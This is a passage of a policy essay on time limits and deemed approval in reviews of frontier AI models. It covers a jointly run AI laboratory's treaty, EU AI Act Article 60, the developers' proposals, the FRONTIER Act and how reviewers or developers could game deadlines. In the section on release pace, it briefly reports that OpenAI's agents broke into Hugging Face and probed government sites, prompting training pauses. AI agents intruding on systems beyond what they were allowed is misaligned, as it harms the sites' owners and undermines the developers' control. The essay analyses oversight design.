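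Referring the hold to ministers makes it harder to maintain, because a minister has to defend it to foreign colleagues who may want something in return. This is most useful against holds that junior officials have placed out of caution. Ministers also need a deadline and a rule for what happens if they can't agree. Otherwise the file may wait at a higher level, as an unresolved American export licence can once it reaches the President.

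### The case for a lasting veto

A government's intelligence agency may learn that a buyer is a front for a weapons programme, but the government can't always prove this to nine other governments without exposing the source. If a second member had to support each objection, the government would in such a case have to choose between exposing the source and dropping its objection.

The other members may also have done less work than the one objecting. Cunningham complained that some governments with the resources to review Iraqi contracts thoroughly had not done so. If he was right, a majority vote would have let members who hadn't checked the goods overrule one that had. Some states would also refuse to join a body that could outvote them on their own security, so without a veto there may be no joint review at all.

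An open-ended hold harms others but has almost no consequences for the government that places it. A fair compromise would let governments keep the veto but make them use it openly. A hold would give the objecting government a fixed time to investigate. After that, it would have to lift the hold or refuse the request in its own name, explaining as much as it safely could. The applicant might still be refused, but it could then change the product or take its case to the objector's allies.

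### A jointly run AI laboratory

Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project sets no review deadline. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds, so it would need the support of partners with about another 15 per cent. If unused votes count towards the total, a proposal that nobody opposed could still fail because too many partners did not vote.

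Under a no-objection version of the same rule, a proposal would pass unless members with more than a third of the votes objected in time. The United States could still block any proposal alone, but it would have to object openly rather than stay silent. Its partners could block a proposal only if those holding about 70 per cent of the partners' combined votes objected. Absent partners would no longer delay the laboratory, but they would lose the protection that silence gives them under the draft. That protection is worth keeping for the release of weights, because nobody can reverse a release.

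The laboratory could also adopt a review list like the one used for Iraq. Members would agree which steps need their approval, such as deploying a model that scores above a set level in tests of cyber or biological capabilities, and the managers would only notify them of the rest. The Iraq list probably reduced the committee's workload more than the time limits did, since it kept more than 95 per cent of applications away from the committee. Technical staff working for all the members could test each model before the members' review period began, much as inspectors examined applications for the Iraq committee. Small governments would then not have to rely only on the managers' claims.

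With AI, good holds would be harder to tell from bad ones than they were in Iraq. Leaving a port without a dredger does obvious harm, whereas Forethought thinks that pausing AI development for a few months could be hugely valuable. But a member government could delay a release to let its own national AI company catch up, and claim it was being cautious. Independent test results would make that excuse harder to defend.

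A list of dangerous AI capabilities would also go out of date faster than a list of pumps and chemicals, which the Security Council had to revise after seven months. If every addition needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States alone could keep a newly discovered danger off the list. The treaty could let a smaller group of members add an item for, say, 90 days, and require the usual two-thirds to keep it there longer.

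## Time limits proposed for frontier AI, tested decision by decision

The EU's AI Act already allows some AI tests to be approved by default. Article 60 lets companies test certain "high-risk" systems in real conditions before selling them, for example a recruitment tool on real job applicants. The company sends its test plan to the national authority, and if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. In countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence, the company must still wait for authorisation.

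The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the 30-day rule and extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026. For now, a company can get silent approval to test a system that doesn't yet have to meet most of the Act's requirements.

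The same amendments added a separate Article 60a for AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. Member states may choose to allow tests of these systems, but the company must first agree a plan with the authority. Lawmakers did not extend the 30-day rule to these tests. They gave no reason, but one may be that a car can do more damage in a short time than a recruitment tool can.

Article 60 is a modest precedent because it doesn't cover the training or release of a frontier model. A test under it can last up to six months, extendable once by another six, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. European lawmakers thus applied deemed approval to a temporary and mostly reversible step, while the American proposals rarely distinguish such steps from lasting ones that are hard to reverse.

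### Releasing a model before the evaluation is finished

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They have proposed quite different rules for what happens if the testers run out of time.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, but OpenAI does not propose a length. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

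Letting the developer release a model when CAISI is late resembles deemed approval, but under OpenAI's plan the developer could also release it after a damning evaluation. So when CAISI is late, the public mainly loses information. Congress could recover much of it by requiring CAISI to finish the evaluation after the release and publish the results.

OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" could cause trouble because it doesn't exclude delays caused by the developer, such as giving CAISI access late or answering its questions slowly. Merger law deals with this problem by keeping the clock stopped until the companies have supplied what the reviewer needs. A law based on OpenAI's plan would need a similar rule.

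In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) objects that the evaluation requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The requirement is weakest when CAISI is overloaded, which is likely to happen when several companies release models at once. Khan sees a legitimate reason to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. But she points out that disclosure and liability can't undo a catastrophe, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

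OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this problem by imposing the requirement only after CAISI has enough expertise and staff. But capacity that is sufficient one year may not be the next. Similarly, an extension helps only if CAISI can finish the work in the extra time.

### Release by default, unless a law allows otherwise

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a stricter version for the government's voluntary framework. Reviews would have a maximum length, and the developer could release its model when time ran out. To keep restricting the model after that, the government would have to invoke a defined legal power and state its basis.

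She would also allow a review to end in only five ways: the government could let the release proceed, add conditions, allow limited deployment, delay for a fixed time to get more evidence, or restrict the model under a law it identifies. It would have to give written reasons for each decision. None of these outcomes would have let the government delay GPT-5.6 without setting an end date.

The "bounded delay" is a possible loophole. If officials can order one whenever they want more evidence, they can fairly easily turn a 30-day review into a 60-day review. De Mooy's requirement for written reasons would help, but limiting each model to one delay would help more.

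Her plan also depends on the government having a suitable law to invoke. De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules by itself, and the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic was legally doubtful. An article in War on the Rocks also distinguishes setting up an evaluator from giving someone the authority to act on its findings. It argues that Congress should do both, with written decisions and strict time limits on any emergency power.

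### Time limits on the government's restrictions

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, but its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets no deadline for reviewing a model. It does offer lawmakers several options that affect timing. Under one, an agency would have to ask a court to block a model. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't specify the period.

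More unusually, the framework also protects the reviewer's time instead of limiting it. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator, and the agency could act if that evaluator had too little time or access for a proper evaluation. For example, it could ban the developer from deploying further models until the problem was corrected, so the developer would gain little from rushing its evaluator.

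This addresses a problem that testers already have. They rely on companies to volunteer access, and one person in the field told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He thought this dependence also explained the short testing windows. A guaranteed minimum testing period would help in such cases, while a deadline for the reviewer would not. A law could set both, for example by giving testers at least 20 days with full access and at most 40.

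The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also applies its deadlines to the government's restrictions. It does not require approval before release, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

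The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. An order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order, but the bill sets no consequence for a late answer.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer requests a hearing on 11 March, the last of the ten days allowed. The Secretary must then decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. He can issue a final order only after deciding on the hearing and while the provisional order is in force. If he hasn't decided by 15 April, the restriction ends, and he can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

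Silence therefore favours the developer here too, but only after an official has claimed that the model is dangerous. A clinical hold works the other way, because it stays in place if the FDA does not respond. The bill's rule is easier to defend as a protection against an official who wants to keep a company's product off the market without proving anything, and harder to defend if the danger is real and the department is merely slow.

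The bill would not have shortened the suspension of Fable 5. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and courts generally couldn't have reviewed it before a final order. But Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic what would end the restriction. The bill would also make emergency orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could perhaps get around this by citing another reason, such as ordinary export control.

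The penalties are large enough to make developers comply. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

### Thirty days, mandatory vetting or no pre-approval

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies, including his own, would at first voluntarily show it their models up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

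Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. In the voluntary stage, a company could release its model if it got no answer within 30 days, but once passing is mandatory, an unfinished test would presumably keep the model off the market, so release would require affirmative approval. The published summaries of his plan don't mention a time limit for the mandatory stage.

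The think tank Third Way would make vetting mandatory from the start. In its memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails vetting should not reach the public. He wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible", but gives no number of days. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

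Castro (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, opposes all of this in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that developers work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also expects politicians to use a power of approval to favour or punish companies, and thinks foreign models would remain available whatever the US government did. He would give CAISI more money and continue voluntary testing.

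A short deadline with release by default addresses much of Castro's complaint about delay, but not the complaint about politics, which the James Madison Institute shares. The institute warns that any choke point will eventually become a political tool, and favours Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's idea that laboratories voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

Sexton replies that the White House already decides which models are released, without a proper process. The Fable case supports him, since Commerce acted while testing was still voluntary. But the Nippon Steel case should make supporters of a statute cautious, because it suggests that a deadline can force an official to decide without ensuring that the decision rests on the evidence. President Biden announced his position before the timed review had begun.

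| Proposal | Time limit | If the reviewer runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set by Congress, length not given | The developer may release the model |
| De Mooy | A maximum period, length not given | Release, unless the government invokes a legal power |
| Anthropic | None for the review itself | Provisional restrictions lapse unless a court upholds them |
| Hassabis, first stage | Up to 30 days | The developer may release, as the review is voluntary |
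| Sexton | "Time-bound" decisions, length not given | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then 90 for a final order | The restriction lapses |

### Thirty or ninety days on the release calendar

Companies now release major models only weeks or months apart. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 84 days later, on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began giving selected customers GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

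Under a 90-day review, each company's first model would still have been waiting when its successor was ready. A 30-day review would have taken up between a third and just over half of the time between the two models. Neither would necessarily reduce the number of releases, because a developer can build its next model during the review. But customers, including those who want to find and fix software vulnerabilities, would get every model later.

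Not every new version needs a full review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when an updated model must go back to CAISI, which could exempt a small update. The thresholds would have to be based on what the model can do and how people can use it, since a reviewer can learn very little from a version number.

Reviewers would have a heavy workload at this pace. If five developers, roughly the number Khan counts at the frontier, each released a major model every ten weeks, CAISI would have 26 reviews a year. On average, about two would be open at any time with a 30-day limit, and about six with a 90-day limit.

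CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing. Spread over 26 reviews, that is less than $600,000 each, even if CAISI did nothing else. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, or about $3.8 million per review. Khan adds that running a finished model is comparatively cheap, so computing is not the main expense. CAISI would need the money mostly for scarce experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and for computers on which it can test models with classified information.

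If CAISI's staff stays the same size, extending the review limit from 30 to 90 days doesn't give each model more expert attention on average, because the same people would have three times as many reviews open at once. The longer limit mostly helps when several models are submitted together or when a test takes weeks to run.

OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 are another point of comparison. In August the company said that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra six days later.

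OpenAI accepted an interruption about half as long as a 30-day review and still released its new model soon afterwards. This weakens the claim that a month's delay would be ruinous. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, which a company under review can't do, and it had an unusually strong reason to pause.

In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, this time until it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Nobody outside the company could have said in advance whether 30 days would be enough. If a review uncovers a problem like this, the time needed depends on how quickly the developer can fix it, so a fixed limit would have to let the government refuse approval.

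### Deemed approval for training and internal use

Most of the proposals apply only from release onward, so a training run could start without any review. If a government required sign-off for training, deemed approval would be fairly safe on the first day, because a reviewer that finishes late can still stop the run. As the run goes on, stopping it becomes more expensive and the model becomes more capable.

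The law could therefore limit deemed approval to the first part of a training run. The developer would start on day 31 but stop at an agreed point to test the partly trained model, and the reviewer would get a second chance to object. The approval would also need to specify which post-training it covers, so that this stage doesn't go unreviewed.

Security shouldn't wait until a model is ready for release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that someone could steal a powerful model or misuse it inside the company, and that testing before release does little about either. A training run that goes ahead because the government missed its deadline should therefore have to meet security requirements that apply automatically, even if no one has reviewed the application.

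Deemed approval works poorly for internal deployment. A company may already be using the model when it asks for permission, and engineers may change it several times before day 30. If everything in the company's request is approved when the government doesn't answer by then, the company has an incentive to include as much as possible.

Helen Toner argues for regular, perhaps quarterly, assessments instead of checks tied to a release date. Her case is strongest for internal deployment, because release checks miss models that a company never releases. OpenAI and Anthropic now propose something similar alongside their other rules. OpenAI wants certified outsiders to assess highly capable internal deployments periodically. Anthropic wants a risk report every six months that covers internal models substantially riskier than its public ones. An independent evaluator would then review the report.

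With regular assessments, nobody has to decide when the clock starts or hold up a launch. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to Astra in 56 days, so a company could build, use and replace a model between two six-monthly reports. Anthropic accepts that more frequent reports may become necessary. Even a quarterly assessment could miss a model like GPT-5.6 when it matters most.

The two approaches could also be combined. A company would continue its ordinary internal uses between assessments, but would need sign-off before giving a model certain new powers, such as starting training runs without a person checking. If the regulator did not respond in time, existing permissions would stay in place and no new ones would be added. The company's daily work could then continue, while the most consequential changes would still have to wait for approval.

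### Deemed approval for services and published weights

Release through a controlled service is the best candidate for deemed approval because a late objection can still have an effect. Anthropic, for example, switched Fable off in an evening. A reviewer that finishes on day 45 could restrict the model after two weeks of use, although customers would keep the results they already had.

However, the government may lack the legal power to impose a restriction that is technically easy. Suppose that on day 30 testers are halfway through their work and are worried, but can't yet show an imminent catastrophic risk. Under De Mooy's rule, the release would go ahead. If the government had to rely on the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have no basis for stopping it. The model would then be available to everyone, even though the testers had good reason to want another two weeks.

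Standard limits on any release allowed by deemed approval would partly fix this. Sexton wants companies to release models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. A law could apply deemed approval only to the first tier. The developer could then serve some customers on day 31, but would need a finished review, or for a second deadline to pass, before opening the service to the public. This would burden the developer more than De Mooy's rule but less than requiring affirmative approval.

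Deemed approval doesn't work for models whose weights will be published. If the review finishes two weeks late and finds that the model can help people make a biological weapon, the developer may already have published the weights, and nobody can recover the copies. A FRONTIER Act emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone acting with them who knows about the order, so it would hardly reach strangers who had already downloaded the model. Khan also notes that the developer of an open model can't observe what happens to it, so a duty to report incidents does little.

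OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines makes no exception for weights. De Mooy would consider the form of release when screening models, but she too would allow release by default when the deadline expires. Sexton comes closest to recognising the problem because he requires decisions to be reversible, but only "to whatever extent possible", and a release of weights can hardly be reversed.

Castro's point about foreign models is the main argument on the other side. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, blocking an American one prevents little harm. But the applicant could cite the Chinese model in its request, and a reviewer could confirm the claim within a few days by comparing the two. Until a comparable model is available, a delay is useful because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

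### A sample timetable for a joint laboratory

The timetable below is an illustration, not taken from any of the proposals. In it, several governments own an AI laboratory, and its managers need permission from a board of those governments. A request fails if members with more than a third of the votes object, and members can also approve it early. The rules below apply if neither happens.

The board has five working days to check that the file is complete, then 30 days to review it. It can pause the clock once, for at most ten days, while the laboratory answers questions. It can also extend the review once, by 30 days, if it gives written reasons. When time runs out, a reversible step goes ahead under limits the members agreed in advance, while an irreversible step goes to ministers named in the treaty.

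Suppose the laboratory asks in March 2027 for approval to offer a new model to 60 hospitals and electricity companies through a controlled service, and to publish the weights of a smaller version.

| Date | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The laboratory files its request | 0 |
| 8 March | The board accepts the file on the fifth working day | 7 |
| 22 March | Reviewers ask how the safeguards work in other languages, and the clock pauses | 21 |
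| 1 April | The clock starts again after ten days | 31 |
| 16 April | The board extends the review because its testers are still waiting for secure computers | 46 |
| 17 May | Time runs out without a decision | 77 |

On 18 May the 60 organisations get access. The agreed limits might require the laboratory to add no customers, keep records of use, and switch the service off within an hour if the board asks. The weights stay locked and the file goes to the ministers. They could have 15 days to decide, as the US President does in a CFIUS case, and would have to announce the result. If they can't agree by 1 June, the request counts as refused and the laboratory can apply again.

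Without the pause and the extension, the review would have ended on 7 April, 37 days after filing. The 77-day maximum is shorter than the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but longer than the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

The board extended this review because it was short of equipment. If its testers had instead found that translated requests got past the safeguards, the service should not have opened just because the fix took longer than 30 days. A rule for such cases could follow the model of a clinical hold. Once the board had recorded a specific danger, its silence would no longer count as approval, and it would have to confirm that the laboratory had fixed the problem. The finding would expire after a set period unless renewed, to keep it from becoming an indefinite hold.

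### How each side could game the timetable

The ten-day limit on pauses protects the laboratory from a reviewer who keeps asking questions, but it also lets the laboratory avoid a question by not answering for ten days, after which the review clock resumes. The treaty could prevent this by closing the application if the laboratory hasn't answered by then.

The managers could also file four requests just before the summer holidays, when the board has fewer staff. They might let customers download a compressed copy of the model for "local use" and describe this irreversible step as a controlled service. Or they could ask to add 60 organisations at a time until most of the public has access. The board would need a rule that counts related requests together.

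Reviewers could also get around the deadlines. They could return the file on the fifth working day because a page is missing, then return the new version because another page is missing. The treaty could allow only one return, with a complete list of what is missing. Reviewers could also extend every review, giving the same reason each time. In most cases CFIUS uses nearly all the time it has, so 77 days could easily become the normal length. Publishing how often the board extends reviews would at least make this visible.

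A reviewer who wants to stop a reversible step could classify it as irreversible and send it to the ministers. The members could reduce this risk by listing the steps in each category beforehand and having independent technical staff decide unclear cases. Agreeing the standard limits in advance is just as important, because a very strict limit, such as three users, would effectively prevent a release.

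The hardest case is a member government that wants to help its own AI company catch up. Its officials could request the pause, draft the reasons for the extension and keep the board from meeting, without the government voting against the request. For the controlled service, the timetable would still end that delay after 77 days. The government could delay the weights more easily, by having its minister withhold agreement, but it would have to do so in public.

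### The case for deemed refusal

The members could instead agree that every request fails if the board hasn't decided by the deadline. The case for this rule is stronger for a joint laboratory than for a private company, which can lose its business because the board didn't read its file. The governments on the board own the laboratory, so if they let its request lapse, outsiders lose only the benefits of the model.

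Deemed refusal is also safer if the members have misclassified a step, because the mistake then leads to a delay rather than a release. For example, they may think a controlled service is reversible and later discover that customers have copied much of the model's capability through distillation. A new board, with inexperienced staff and untested lists, would probably make several such mistakes in its first years. It could start with deemed refusal and relax the rule later, much as Hassabis would make tests compulsory only after they had proved reliable.

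The managers would also lose most of their reasons to game the timetable. An unfinished review would always end in refusal, so they would gain nothing by filing before the holidays or leaving a question unanswered.

Reviewers would no longer need their tricks, however, because a government could stop a release by doing nothing. Forethought's draft treaty has the same weakness, since silence can have the same effect as a vote against. The hospitals in the example might wait months for a useful model because the board never found time to meet.

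A right to a recorded vote would remove part of that problem. If the board let a request expire, the managers could demand a vote within ten working days, and only the governments that took part would be counted. A government that wanted to stop the controlled service would then have to vote against it on the record. For a release of the weights, the treaty could count absent governments as opposed, since the board can't undo a release that too few of them have examined.
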